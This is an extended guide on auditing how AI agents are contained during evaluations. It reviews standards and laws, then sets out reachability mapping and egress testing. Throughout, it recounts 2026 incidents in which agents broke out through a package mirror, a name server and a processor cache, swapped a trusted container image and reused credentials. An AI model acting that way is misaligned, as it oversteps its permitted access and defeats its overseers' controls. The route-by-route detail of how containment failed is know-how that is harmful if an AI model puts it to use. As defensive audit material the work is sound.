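The agencies call the practices voluntary, and National Law Review notes that they are expressly not legal or compliance guidance. Their wording also makes it hard to judge whether an operator followed them. The agencies ask operators, in practice 1.5, to restrict an agent's network access "via a strict allowlist where possible" and to route any access it needs through a monitored gateway. UK AISI believed that its agents needed the internet to download tools, so it could have argued in good faith that a strict allowlist was not possible. OpenAI did route its agents' access through an internal service, but the agents got out through it.

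Other practices deal with this weakness better. The agencies say operators should assume that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", and should test their controls with both people and AI systems before using them. An auditor could check fairly easily that such a test took place. But the agencies do not say how long the test should last, how skilled the testers should be or what result is good enough, so a weak test could satisfy the wording.

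In the sentence on testing that Johnson quotes, the agencies tell organisations to use AI systems to attack the controls only where an out-of-scope action could not harm critical systems. Johnson reads the passage more broadly, as a warning against relying solely on AI to monitor and restrain other AI. The restriction matters to an auditor because the test itself could become an incident. The agencies also leave the testing of critical systems to future work.

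Most of the technical practices refer to an outcome in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a widely used general scheme for managing security. The practices on single-use infrastructure, hidden communication channels and network access all refer to the same outcome, protecting networks and environments from unauthorised access. A company may have years of good audit results for that outcome, all based on defences against human intruders, without ever having considered an agent that starts inside the environment. The practice on giving agents clear instructions about scope has no such reference, presumably because ordinary security frameworks never had to cover telling a program under test which targets it may attack.

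In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents*, the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga also criticizes the document's scope. He objects that the agencies wrote for the laboratories, although about half of the incidents he counts reached an outside party, and that the monitoring practice lists the model, harness, host and network but omits identity, meaning the accounts, tokens and permissions through which an agent acts on other people's systems. The first objection is slightly overstated, since practice 8 covers notifying those outside parties, but the omission of identity is a real gap for an audit. In July, OpenAI's agents used other people's credentials. The records of the services that accept a credential are useful evidence in such cases because the agent did not write them.

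The practices may gain some force without any new law. A lawyer writing in National Law Review expects them to become the benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably, and expects the new definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and litigation. No court has to follow this forecast, but a developer that ignored the practices and then had an incident would find it hard to justify that decision.

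### Rules that developers and evaluators wrote

Anthropic published its practices for external partners on August 31, seven weeks before the agencies published theirs. It has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to these practices. They apply in full wherever a partner runs cyber evaluations with its own harness, sandbox or agents, and do not apply to customers of the safeguarded products. Anthropic says it follows the same rules internally.

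The rules are stricter and easier to test than the federal ones. By default the sandbox has no internet access and may connect only to the model's API, with the access keys stored elsewhere. The evaluator must verify this configuration before every evaluation. Partners should also have the model try to escape under close supervision, confirm that each challenge is solvable, write the scope into the prompt as an instruction, and monitor runs live. An auditor could have failed Irregular's environments on the no-internet rule with one connection attempt. Under the same rule, the auditor would at least have had reason to question a package mirror that can itself reach the internet.

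The rules have two gaps. First, some evaluations may still have internet access. For these, Anthropic works with the evaluator to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its scope, but the post does not define "reliably". Second, the post does not name anyone outside the arrangement to check compliance, so for now the developer that wants the results also sets the terms. These are contract terms between a customer and its suppliers, and another developer using the same supplier may ask for something different.

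The AI Evaluator Forum has a standard for evaluators, called AEF-1. SecureBio, which evaluates biological risks and helped write the standard, explains how it applies it under five headings: sufficient access, conflicts of interest, freedom of analysis, transparent methods, and protection of sensitive information. Under these rules, SecureBio takes no funding that depends on its results, and developers have no authority to redact its findings to hide poor performance. An auditor can adopt much of this for its own conduct.

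None of the five headings covers containment. Under the first, SecureBio asks for model versions without safety filters or safety training, which makes containment more important. SecureBio does reserve the right to change or decline an evaluation if protections against harmful use of its testing are inadequate, and it lists this commitment as its own addition to AEF-1. An evaluator could still meet all the independence rules SecureBio describes and run its tests in an open environment.

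The Frontier Model Forum's guidance excludes auditing and regulatory compliance. The Forum wants assessors to show that they can handle privileged access before they receive it, but the controls it describes are meant to protect confidential information. It also says the field has yet to develop secure testing environments for dangerous capabilities.

No outside standard determines when an evaluator can resume work after an incident, so the evaluator decides for itself. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes one such decision. After its July incident, the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and set three conditions for resuming them: tighter control of internet access, real-time monitoring, and a reassessment of how it designs evaluations and their environments. The National Cyber Security Centre supported this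 work, and on October 1 the institute announced that it had made the changes and could resume most of its work. The conditions match what went wrong, and publishing them lets outsiders judge them, but the institute both chose the conditions and decided that it had met them.

### Security standards written for other purposes

*Securing AI Model Weights*, published in 2024 by the research institute RAND, defines five security levels that many people in the field now cite. Each level corresponds to a more capable attacker than the last, from amateurs to the best-resourced states. An auditor could assess a laboratory against a level, but the levels measure how hard it is to steal the weights, so a laboratory could do well and still fail to contain a model during an evaluation.

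NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, is more useful, although it too predates the problem. US federal agencies have to apply it, and anyone else may. One control covers a system's boundary, and an optional extension requires the boundary to block all network traffic unless someone has approved an exception. A companion document, SP 800-53A, gives a procedure for assessing each control. The assessor examines documents and settings, interviews staff and tests the mechanism, then marks each item "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". The ten practices lack a conformity procedure like this. But the controls assume that the organisation's own software generally won't work against it, so an assessor has to treat the agent as a potential attacker even though neither document requires this.

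ISO/IEC 27001, the main international standard for managing information security, has all four features that a recognised standard needs. Accredited firms audit organisations against it and can refuse a certificate. ISO/IEC 42001 works the same way for AI management, and ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the firms that audit against 42001. Certification under 27001 or 42001 applies to a *management system*, the policies and routines an organisation uses to identify and deal with risks. The organisation chooses which of its parts the certificate covers. It could leave out its evaluation infrastructure, or include it and accept the risk of an open connection. An auditor who receives such a certificate should read its scope before relying on it.

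None of these documents grades the sandbox itself. In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of the software company Coder goes through the best-known security frameworks for AI and reaches the same conclusion. Some catalogue threats or attack techniques, others deal with organisational risk, and one ranks how much an agent may do without a human. The exception he found is a community project of March 2026, the agent sandbox taxonomy, which is still under review. It divides a sandbox into seven layers, including the network boundary, credentials and the ability to observe the agent, and scores the strength of each from 0 to 4:

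- **0:** nothing enforces the limit.
- **1:** the limit works only if the agent's process cooperates.
- **2:** software enforces it, and the process cannot bypass it from inside, but an operator could reconfigure it.
- **3:** the core of the operating system enforces it, and nobody can reverse it once it is on.
- **4:** the limit is structural.

The scale gives different scores to settings that look alike in a design document. The network boundary in Irregular's environments would score 0, since nothing blocked outgoing connections. A deny list that stops working when the agent runs in another mode would probably score 1. The scale would have been less useful for OpenAI's mirror, because the block on direct connections was strong and the flaw was in a service the sandbox was allowed to use. The taxonomy also has no pass mark and no accredited assessors, but its levels are precise enough for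 an auditor to use as criteria.

| Document | Author | Status | Coverage of containment | Could an auditor issue a pass or fail? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten key practices | NIST, NSA and CISA | Voluntary guidance, October 2026 | Direct and broad | Only after turning them into criteria |
| Practices for external partners | Anthropic | Commitments it asks of its testers, August 2026 | Direct, for cyber evaluations | On several points, yes; no outside checker named |
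| AEF-1 | AI Evaluator Forum | Standard that its members adopt | None in SecureBio's account | On the evaluator's independence, not on containment |
| Guidance on third-party assessments | Frontier Model Forum | Description of members' practice | Slight | No |
| Security levels for weights | RAND | Research report, 2024 | Overlaps where weights could leave | On weight security only |
| Agent sandbox taxonomy | Community project | Under review, March 2026 | Direct, for the sandbox | It gives scores, with no pass mark |
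| SP 800-53 and 800-53A | NIST | Binding on US federal agencies | General boundary controls | Yes, control by control |
| ISO/IEC 27001 and 42001 | ISO and IEC | International standards with accredited certification | Only if the organisation includes it | Yes, on the management system |

#### Building criteria from the parts

An auditor can combine these documents because they have different weaknesses. For network access, for example, the ten practices identify the subject, Anthropic's rules provide a default strict enough that an operator could fail it, and SP 800-53A provides the method. The criterion might read: "No sandbox can open a connection to a destination outside the approved list, and the operator's records show every refused attempt." The auditor would examine the live settings, interview whoever approved the list, and try connecting to destinations outside it. If any connection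 succeeded, the finding would be "other than satisfied", however good the design document was.

Exceptions need the same treatment, or evaluators could use "where possible" to excuse any lapse. A workable rule is that each exception must have a named approver, a reason tied to the task, a list of the models it covers and an expiry date. UK AISI's open access would have failed the part of this rule about which models are covered.

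The result is an audit in NTIA's sense, because it has stated criteria that an environment can fail. It has less authority than a certificate under a recognised standard, because the auditor and the client chose the criteria themselves. Readers can compare passes from two auditors only if both publish their criteria.

### What the law requires

A law could supply the missing authority by requiring an audit and saying what the auditor must examine. The measures below mostly do neither.

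| Measure | Status | Does it require an audit? | Would the audit reach evaluation environments? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | The act is law; signing the code is voluntary | For some high-risk products; for general-purpose models the code calls for outside evaluators | No, except through parts of the security commitments |
| California SB 813 | Bill, as introduced in 2025 | No; certification would be optional | Only if the certifying body chose to include them |
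| California AB 1405 | Bill, as drafted in 2025 | No; it would regulate auditors | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Law, effective January 1, 2027 | No | No |
| White House accord | Voluntary agreement, September 29, 2026 | The companies promise an external auditor | Not clear |

Under the EU AI Act, companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Companies that sign the July 2025 code of practice can use it to show that they comply. Its chapter on safety and security calls for qualified independent evaluators, with some exceptions, but their job is to evaluate the model rather than its containment. The security commitments come closer to containment. They cover a model that copies itself out or sabotages its developer as a kind of insider threat, and they include sandboxes among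 the protections. But they mainly aim to protect the model's weights, so a developer might meet them even if an agent could attack an unrelated company from the test environment.

The act also excludes research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. For the most capable models, however, the European Commission's guidelines treat the duties as applying throughout the model's life, starting with its main training run. A pre-release test may therefore fall under the law, but the law gives an auditor no criteria for containment.

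The two California bills would create parts of an audit system but would not require an audit. As introduced, SB 813 would let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would gain some protection in lawsuits over harm. Such a body could write a containment standard and audit developers against it, roughly as the payment card system does, but it could also leave out evaluation environments. AB 1405 would set up a state register of AI auditors, with rules on conflicts of interest and a way to report misconduct. This addresses the shortage of qualified auditors, although a register is better evidence of who is accountable than of who is competent.

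New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act will require large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but it does not require an independent audit. If a framework describes how the developer contains agents under test, an auditor can check whether that description is accurate.

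The same two questions apply to Illinois' SB 315. An audit duty limited to checking whether a developer follows its own published framework would not cover evaluation environments that the framework doesn't mention.

Six technology companies agreed in the White House accord to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Nobody can enforce the accord in court. "Internal controls" could include the controls around an evaluation, but could just as easily mean financial-style checks on who approves a release. An auditor appointed under the accord would need to settle which meaning applies in the terms of engagement.

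Congress has so far concentrated on reporting. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill that would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours. A reporting duty gives companies some reason to detect incidents quickly, but it applies only after containment has failed, and operators can't report failures they haven't noticed.

### Drafts and committees to watch

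NIST is the most likely source of a firmer standard. Its Task Group 8, part of a consortium of outside organisations that advises NIST, works on agent capabilities, monitoring and containment, and the group's members commented on the ten practices before publication. According to MeriTalk, there is a wider plan in NIST's Internal Report 8621, which followed a workshop in May with more than 400 participants. NIST intends to revise SP 800-61, its main guidance on incident response. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunction and unintended actions that may cause harm. NIST may also revise its guidance on managing logs. The plan sets no deadlines and deals only with guidance on handling incidents, so a revised SP 800-61 would help an auditor judge the response to a breakout more than the boundary that should have prevented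 it.

The workshop did identify a problem that a containment standard would have to solve. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that isolating one machine may not stop an agent, because the agent can have access to many tools and connected services. Participants wanted containment to be based on the agent's permissions, and they wanted a way to revoke its credentials. This would fill part of the identity gap that Mitiga's executive found in the October practices.

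NIST began a separate programme on standards for AI agents in February 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative*, the programme aims to support industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agent security and identity, and NIST asked for comments on technical safeguards and methods of assessment. The programme is mostly about helping businesses adopt agents securely. Methods that show whether a deployed agent stays within its permissions might well work for evaluations too, although evaluators deliberately give agents hostile tasks that a business would not.

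International standards committees are working on related subjects. ISO and IEC have a series on testing AI systems, ISO/IEC 42119, and a project on security threats to AI systems, ISO/IEC 27090, in which the AI system is largely the target of attacks. ETSI, a European standards body, sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems in EN 304 223. These include separate environments for development and tuning, with technical controls to keep them apart. But ETSI did not design the requirements for systems that researchers build only to study and never deploy, so they might not cover an unreleased research model like the one that attacked Hugging Face.

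CEN and CENELEC, the European bodies that write standards in support of EU law, are focusing on the AI Act's high-risk systems, such as AI in medical devices or recruitment. Those standards will come with a formal way to show conformity, but they cover products on the market, and evaluation environments have no equivalent. The Australian government's cyber security site now has a publication called *Securing AI testing environments*, which is worth reading alongside the US practices when choosing audit criteria.

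## Mapping what the evaluation can reach

A containment audit starts with a map of the evaluation topology. The auditor should draw it from the live configuration, meaning the settings that the running machines and network equipment use, because design documents only record the intended setup.

An operator can export most of the live configuration: firewall rules, routing tables, the permissions of each account, and the secrets loaded onto each machine. The auditor can then compare these exports with traffic records from a recent run. If the records contain a connection that is not on the map, the map is incomplete. But a permitted connection belongs on the map even if nobody has used it, because an agent may still use it.

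Takashita (2026) tested this principle in *Reachability, Not Observation* by planting eight holes in the code of a trading application. One check caught all eight by tracing which parts of the program could reach which others. The application's earlier safeguard, a list of forbidden text strings, caught two. Takashita built the application and chose the holes, so other systems may give a different ratio. The list caught fewer because it covered only the routes its writer thought of, a limit that applies to any list of forbidden items.

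Some live settings also look stricter than they are. An operator may configure a sandbox to send its traffic through a proxy, an intermediary server that filters requests. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, warns that the model can see and remove this setting, so "proxy configuration is connectivity, not containment". The block has to be in the network, outside the sandbox. The filter in *Avalon-M1* (2026), another paper on training, has a mode that logs the requests it would refuse but lets them through. This is useful for testing new rules, but an auditor who read the rules without checking the mode would think the network was closed.

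### What goes on the map

In Practice 1.4 of *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), NIST, NSA and CISA ask operators to map possible channels for unauthorised communication inside and outside their own systems. The agencies don't list the components to include, but the 2026 incidents suggest most of them.

| Item | What the auditor records |
|---|---|
| Sandboxes | Permitted connections, and what the agent can do with its tools |
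| Hosts | Which runs share a machine, and which credentials the machine holds |
| Package mirrors and caches | Whether they fetch live content, and who can write to them |
| Name server | Whether it forwards queries to outside servers |
| Model endpoint | Where the access keys are, and whether an agent could run the model unmonitored |
| Grader | Which of the agent's files it opens, and with what network access |
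| Log store | Who can write to it, and where it sends copies |
| Credentials | Which services accept each one, what it permits, and when it expires |
| Cloud control systems | Which accounts can create machines, routes or public entry points |
| Vendor machines | Who operates them and who can change them |
| Links between runs | Shared logins, storage, services and hardware |

Supporting services are easy to leave out of the map. On September 20, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs contacted a public chatbot through the environment's name server, which translates website names into network addresses. The server was forwarding queries to the outside, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados*. OpenAI had also kept some connections for metrics, logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet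 access over security risks* reports that when OpenAI set its own agents to attack these services, the agents found flaws in almost every one, which gave them limited internet access.

Cloud machines also have a metadata service, which is easy to forget. It is an address where a machine can look up information about itself and often get temporary credentials. Every sandbox in *Arctic-SWE* tries to reach three such addresses when it starts, and the run fails immediately if any of them responds. An auditor can ask for the results of a check like this, which are better evidence that the addresses are blocked than the rule that is supposed to block them.

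A list of the agent's tools is not enough to establish what it can do in the sandbox. Takashita inventoried one coding agent's tools and sorted them by effect. Five of ten effects were still available through the command shell even with every named tool for them removed. An agent with a shell can probably do most of what the sandbox's permissions allow, whichever tools the evaluators think they have given it.

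The auditor should map each credential as a connection, because whoever holds it can use every service that accepts it. The auditor should also test each credential and record what it permits, since the login that OpenAI called a reader credential also allowed uploads. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) recommends giving workloads only fake credentials unless real ones are indispensable. An operator who does this leaves the auditor far fewer connections to trace.

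#### Approved destinations

Approving a site by name allows access to everything on it, including any page that accepts uploads. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for securing agents on the Kubernetes cluster system, advises operators to approve outside services this way because their numeric addresses change. According to OpenAI, agents that could reach the web through a controlled cache used that access in May to create a repository on Hugging Face. The filter in *Avalon-M1* can distinguish individual pages and allow reading while refusing writing. The map needs the same level of detail. Otherwise, a site where agents can publish files will look like one they can only download from.

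#### Links between runs

Separate runs can affect each other through anything they share. The package mirror at OpenAI also supplied container images, the templates from which evaluations build their machines. In July an agent replaced a trusted image in the mirror's storage with its own. OpenAI found no evidence that any evaluation ran the substitute, but the shared mirror gave one run a way to affect others.

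One run can affect another even if they don't overlap in time. On July 19, agents using a different model found material that earlier agents had left in the mirror's storage and used it to regain administrator access. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend single-use infrastructure where possible, but this removes leftover material only if the shared services, as well as the sandboxes, are single-use.

Hardware can link runs too. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI's test agents found a way to communicate through a processor's cache, the small, fast memory inside the chip. A network diagram would not show this link, so the auditor also needs a record of which runs share a physical machine.

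#### Changes during a run

The map can also change during a run. In *Avalon-M1*, some sandboxes have broader network access during setup or grading than while the agent is working. Takashita uses four machines, numbered 0 to 3, to show how a single inspection can mislead. At even steps, 0 is connected to 1, and 2 to 3. At odd steps, 0 is connected to 2, and 1 to 3. Someone who inspects at an even step finds no connection between that step's two pairs, yet machine 0 can reach machine 3 in two steps through machine 1.

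An agent could leave a file while its access is narrow, and the grader could open it later when access is broader. The auditor should therefore draw a map for each phase and look for routes that continue from one phase into a later one. Each map needs a date and a configuration version so that readers can tell when it is out of date.

### Counting the failures between the agent and the outside

Once the map exists, reachability becomes a graph problem. Each component is a node. An arrow runs from A to B if anyone who controls A could send traffic to B, log in to it or try to break into it. The agent starts with control of its sandbox. A component *fails* if the agent can make it do anything that its own connections and credentials permit. The agent can reach an outside system if a route leads there and every component on it that should have stopped the agent has failed.

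The useful number is the fewest failures that would open any route:

$$k = \min_{P} \sum_{v \in P} w(v)$$

Here $P$ is a route from the sandbox to an outside system, and $v$ is a component on that route. The weight $w(v)$ is 1 if the component must fail before the agent can pass, and 0 otherwise. This is a shortest-path problem, which standard software can solve even for a large map.

In Irregular's environments, $k$ was 0 because the connection was already open. In OpenAI's, $k$ was 1 in July because the package mirror alone was enough. An auditor can also calculate $k$ for other destinations, such as a neighbouring run. Between OpenAI's runs, $k$ was 0 until the July rebuild because agents shared a login to the mirror.

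#### A worked example

Consider an invented evaluation with seven components: a sandbox, the host machine that runs it, a package mirror, a grader, a log store, a firewall, and a cloud control system with which staff create machines and change network rules. The live configuration shows the following:

- The sandbox can send requests to the mirror and answers to the grader.
- An agent that broke out of the sandbox would control the host.
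- The host's outgoing traffic goes to the firewall, which refuses it.
- The host has a credential for the cloud control system that should only let it report its status.
- The mirror fetches packages from public registries, and the firewall lets its traffic through.
- The grader writes to the log store, which sends metrics to an outside company through another exception in the firewall.

The sandbox has no direct connection to the internet, so an attempt to open a web page from inside it would fail, as the evaluators intended. But the mirror can reach the internet. If an agent can make the mirror contact an address the agent chooses, no other control would stop the agent from reaching that address.

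| Route to the outside | Failures needed as built | After closing the mirror's outside access | After further changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Host and firewall | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Grader and log store | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Host and cloud control system | 2 | 2 | No route |
| **Fewest failures ($k$)** | **1** | **2** | **3** |

An operator might respond by adding a second firewall behind the existing one. If the second firewall also let the mirror's traffic through, $k$ would still be 1.

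*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, a 2026 study that had to contain agents able to copy themselves, used a better design. The agents could install software from a cache that served only content fetched in advance, and a separate control blocked outgoing traffic from the cache's server. If the invented evaluation did the same, staff would fill the mirror before the run, and the firewall would block the mirror's outgoing traffic during the run. An agent would then need both the mirror and the firewall to fail, so $k$ would rise to 2.

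All four routes now need two failures, so the operator can raise $k$ again only by changing all of them. It could add a second firewall that refuses everything, stop the log store from sending metrics outside, and remove the host's credential for the cloud control system. These changes would raise $k$ to three.

The count gives a small firewall and a large third-party program the same weight. An auditor should therefore also report the shortest routes, so that readers can judge how hard each failure would be. The tests that confirm the map should start with those routes.

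### Why layers must fail independently

The count of three also assumes that each failure is a separate event. If both firewalls load their rules from the same file, one wrong line in it opens both, and the true count is two.

The cost of shared failures is easy to calculate. Suppose that each of two layers has a 1% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, both layers fail together 0.01% of the time (0.01 × 0.01). Reliability engineers use the *beta-factor model* for layers that are not fully independent. In this model, β is the share of each layer's failures that come from a cause common to all the layers. If $q$ is the chance that one layer fails, then:

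$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx \beta q + \left[(1-\beta)q\right]^2$$

With $q$ at 1% and β at 0.1, the common cause contributes 0.1% and the independent failures contribute 0.0081%. The total is about 0.11%, roughly eleven times the figure for independent layers.

A third layer with the same common cause would only reduce the total to about 0.10%, because that cause would disable all three. Halving β while keeping two layers would reduce it to about 0.06%. An operator that already has two good layers may therefore gain more by making them more independent than by adding another.

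These figures are better for comparing designs than for predicting breakouts. Engineers developed the model for equipment that fails at random, whereas an agent searches for flaws. The chance that a layer fails rises with the number of agents searching and the time they have, and it rises further if they share what they find, as OpenAI's agents did. Auditors will also rarely have a defensible value for β. But they can list everything that two layers have in common, such as administrator accounts, software, configuration files and physical machines, and check whether a fault in any of them would disable both layers.

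The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that enforces network policy separately from sandbox isolation, so that the network limits don't depend on which type of sandbox a run uses. But the network component reuses part of gVisor, which also isolates some of the sandboxes, and a flaw in the shared code could conceivably affect both layers. All permitted traffic then passes through one egress service that the whole cluster shares. The service helps accountability by recording which sandbox made each request, but a failure there could affect every run at once.

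An agent that can change the controls can be a common cause of their failure. In the worm experiments, agents sometimes rewrote their own code after a failed attempt. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* therefore does not treat any protection inside the virtual machine as a boundary, and puts enforcement where the agent has no privileges. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* applies the same rule to control systems, logs and shutdown mechanisms, which should use accounts and machines the agent under test cannot access.

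### What OpenAI changed after July

OpenAI first cut connections, then redesigned the environment. From July 20, it initially blocked all outgoing network access for workloads in the affected environment, deleted their private links to the web cache, and eventually removed the package mirror. By mid-August it had also reduced standing privileges, which are permissions that accounts hold all the time, and removed shared services that might be vulnerable, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Many workloads had yet to move to the new environments.

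The new design assumes that an agent may already have compromised any one workload, service or machine. OpenAI describes several network changes, and an auditor would need different evidence for each.

| Change | What an auditor would ask to see |
|---|---|
| Workloads can contact only approved destinations | The live list, with an owner and a reason for each entry; whether shared services and private links are on it; recent refusals |
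| High-risk workloads have no internet access, direct or transitive, apart from a cached service | The cache's own outgoing rules; the workloads that may fetch live pages, and who approved each one |
| Separate network controls at the sandbox and at the wider cluster | Both sets of live rules; the accounts, software and files that each depends on |
| Workloads and compromised services cannot alter their own network boundary | The permissions of every account that a workload could reach; a refused attempt to create a new route |
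| Supporting services are isolated, restricted or replaced | The services that remain, and everything each can contact |

OpenAI had a specific reason to stop workloads from altering their boundary, because its agents had created public entry points in July. Two layers of network control would give little protection against an agent that could rewrite the rules of both, so the auditor should check who has permission to change those rules before giving the operator credit for two layers.

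The September name-server incident happened after OpenAI had published this design. According to the company statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the agent escaped what OpenAI calls an offline world, a stored copy of web pages that agents can browse without touching live sites. Diario TI reports that OpenAI then added blocks in two independent layers and restricted name queries to approved domains and record types. These fixes follow the same principles as the August design, so the principles were probably sound but not fully applied to the name server. An inventory of every service that could pass data outside might have revealed this gap.

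OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, reports that the company now trains its most advanced models, and runs most evaluations, without live internet access. But Diario TI notes that the environment is not completely separate from outside networks, because staff need some connections to run and monitor experiments. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described network and cloud perimeters that cut the entire cluster off from the internet. Both descriptions can be true if "the internet" excludes those operational connections. An auditor should ask for a list of the remaining connections.

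OpenAI says that in its own attack tests, its agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. This doesn't rule out routes that were difficult to use or that the monitors would have noticed. According to Diario TI, outside evaluators cautioned that they had not verified all the fixes.

### Who owns each component

When a vendor builds part of the environment, there may be no single company that can map all of it. Siddik concludes from the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic that the evaluation environment is part of the security boundary. If so, the vendor's machines are also part of that boundary, even if the developer has never seen their settings.

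For each component, the auditor should record who operates it, who can change it, who supplies its software and who can show its live configuration. These can be different organisations. OpenAI operated its package mirror, but another company, JFrog, wrote the software. OpenAI could restrict what the mirror connected to but relied on JFrog to fix the flaws in the software.

Connections between two companies also need an owner. Suppose that in the invented evaluation, a vendor runs the firewall and the developer supplies the mirror. The vendor might let the mirror's traffic through, assuming that the developer limits what the mirror can fetch. The developer might leave the mirror unrestricted, assuming that the firewall will block anything improper. The route would then be open even though each company could have described its own component accurately.

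The developer and the vendor can find such gaps by drawing the map separately, each from the configuration it controls, and comparing the results. Any connection on only one map needs an explanation before the run, as does any connection on both maps that each company says the other is responsible for limiting. Anthropic and Irregular might have discovered their misunderstanding this way, because the internet connection would have been on Irregular's map and missing from Anthropic's.

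An auditor can check the vendor's half only with the vendor's permission, so the developer should secure that access in the contract. If the vendor still refuses to show a component's settings, the auditor should assume that the component does not hold and give it a weight of 0 in the graph. If the invented evaluation had closed its mirror's outside access but the vendor would not show the firewall's rules, $k$ would fall from 2 back to 1. Singh and colleagues propose a similar rule for test environments in general, under which the weakest piece of necessary evidence limits the whole claim.

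## Testing whether the boundary holds

The map shows which connections should be closed, and the auditor tries them to check that they are closed. Most of these tests need no hacking skill, because they only check whether an ordinary connection goes through. The auditor should finish them before having a person or a model try to break through the boundary, because those attempts take more effort and a failed one is weaker evidence that the boundary holds.

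### Trying the connections

The first test runs inside the sandbox, with the same machine image, user account and network settings that the agent will have. The host machine and the harness may follow different rules, so a test from either could give the wrong result. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a precedent for testing from inside called SandboxEval, which checks an evaluation framework for data leaks, unauthorised file changes and unwanted network access while untrusted code runs in it.

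The auditor tries every kind of destination that the map marks as closed. These normally include a public website, an outside name server, the cloud metadata service, another run's sandbox and the systems staff use to manage the environment. The auditor should try the website by its IP address as well as its name. If only the name lookup fails, the site will look unreachable even though the connection to it is open.

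One of the destinations should be an internet server that the auditor controls, so that the auditor can check its log to see whether a request arrived. Any traffic that leaves the sandbox counts as egress, even if no reply comes back, and from inside the sandbox a lost reply looks the same as a blocked request.

#### Checking the test itself

A connection can fail for reasons unrelated to containment. The sandbox may lack the program the test uses, the destination may be offline, or the auditor may have mistyped an address. In each case the boundary would appear closed even though the auditor had not tested it.

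The auditor can guard against this with a *positive control*, a case where the auditor already knows the right answer. In a copy of the environment, the operator opens a path that leads only to the auditor's server, and the auditor repeats the test. If the test does not detect the open path, the auditor cannot rely on its earlier result.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, compare five sandbox products and count inconclusive results as neither passes nor fails, a rule auditors could copy. They also found that results can depend on which part of a product is tested. In one product, the main thread of the isolating program had no filter on its requests to the operating system, but the other 32 threads did. Earlier measurements covered only the main thread and therefore underestimated the product's protection. Checking only one thread could just as easily miss a weakness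 in another.

| Inside the sandbox | Auditor's outside server | Positive control | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection fails | Receives nothing | Test reports the open path | Pass |
| Connection fails | Receives the request | Either result | Fail, because traffic left |
| Connection succeeds | Receives the request | Either result | Fail |
| Connection succeeds | Receives nothing | Either result | Inconclusive until the auditor knows what answered |
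| Connection fails | Receives nothing | Test misses the open path | Inconclusive |

#### Testing each layer separately

When a connection from the sandbox fails, the auditor knows that something blocked it but not what. In the invented evaluation used for the map, the sandbox's own rules might be the only thing blocking connections while the firewall behind them lets everything through, and nobody would notice until an agent broke out of the sandbox.

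The auditor should repeat the test from the host machine, as if an agent had already taken it over, and then from the mirror, the grader and the log store. From each position, the auditor checks whether anything outside that component's approved list responds. If someone had done this at OpenAI, a test from the package mirror's machine would have shown that it could connect to sites other than package registries, even if the tester knew nothing about the flaws in the mirror's software that agents later used.

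The auditor also needs to check what the services that the sandbox is allowed to contact will do on its behalf. The auditor can request something other than a package from the package mirror, or query the name server for an outside domain. Under Anthropic's default rules, the model's API is the only permitted connection, so the auditor should find out whether that API offers web search or any other tool that fetches outside content. The auditor also needs to test the boundary between runs by writing a file in one sandbox and looking for it from another.

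#### Testing again after a change

A pass applies only to the environment as it was at the time of the test. OpenAI warns in its technical report that gaps often come from human error or from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks. A change to a system that appears to have nothing to do with security may also open a gap. An operator who retests only after "security changes" would miss such gaps.

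It is safer to run the connectivity test automatically before each run and to block the run unless every result is a pass. Some runs in the 2026 incidents lasted more than 30 hours, so a long run also needs tests while it is under way. OpenAI is adding automated probes that regularly check whether its controls still work.

A new model is also a change, even if the environment stays the same. The connectivity results remain valid, because a closed connection is closed to any model that simply tries it. But an older model's failed attempt to break out is weak evidence that a more capable one would fail.

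### Containers, user-space kernels and small virtual machines

Connectivity tests don't show how hard it would be for an agent to break out of its sandbox onto the host. That depends largely on what separates the agent's code from the host's *kernel*, the core of the operating system, which controls the hardware and decides what each program may do.

A container shares the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel may let the agent out. A *user-space kernel* is an ordinary program that imitates a kernel, handling most of the agent's requests itself and passing only a few to the host's kernel. A small virtual machine, or *microVM*, has its own kernel and runs on simulated hardware. An agent that took over that kernel would still need to exploit a flaw in the software that simulates the hardware, or in the host, to escape.

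Andronchik and Lokhmakov compared products of all three kinds in May 2026. To measure the attack surface, they counted how many of 14 operating-system features linked to past breakouts were still reachable. They also counted the flaws published over 24 months, checked how old each product's isolation software was, and looked for public evidence of *fuzzing*, in which developers feed a program large numbers of malformed inputs to expose flaws.

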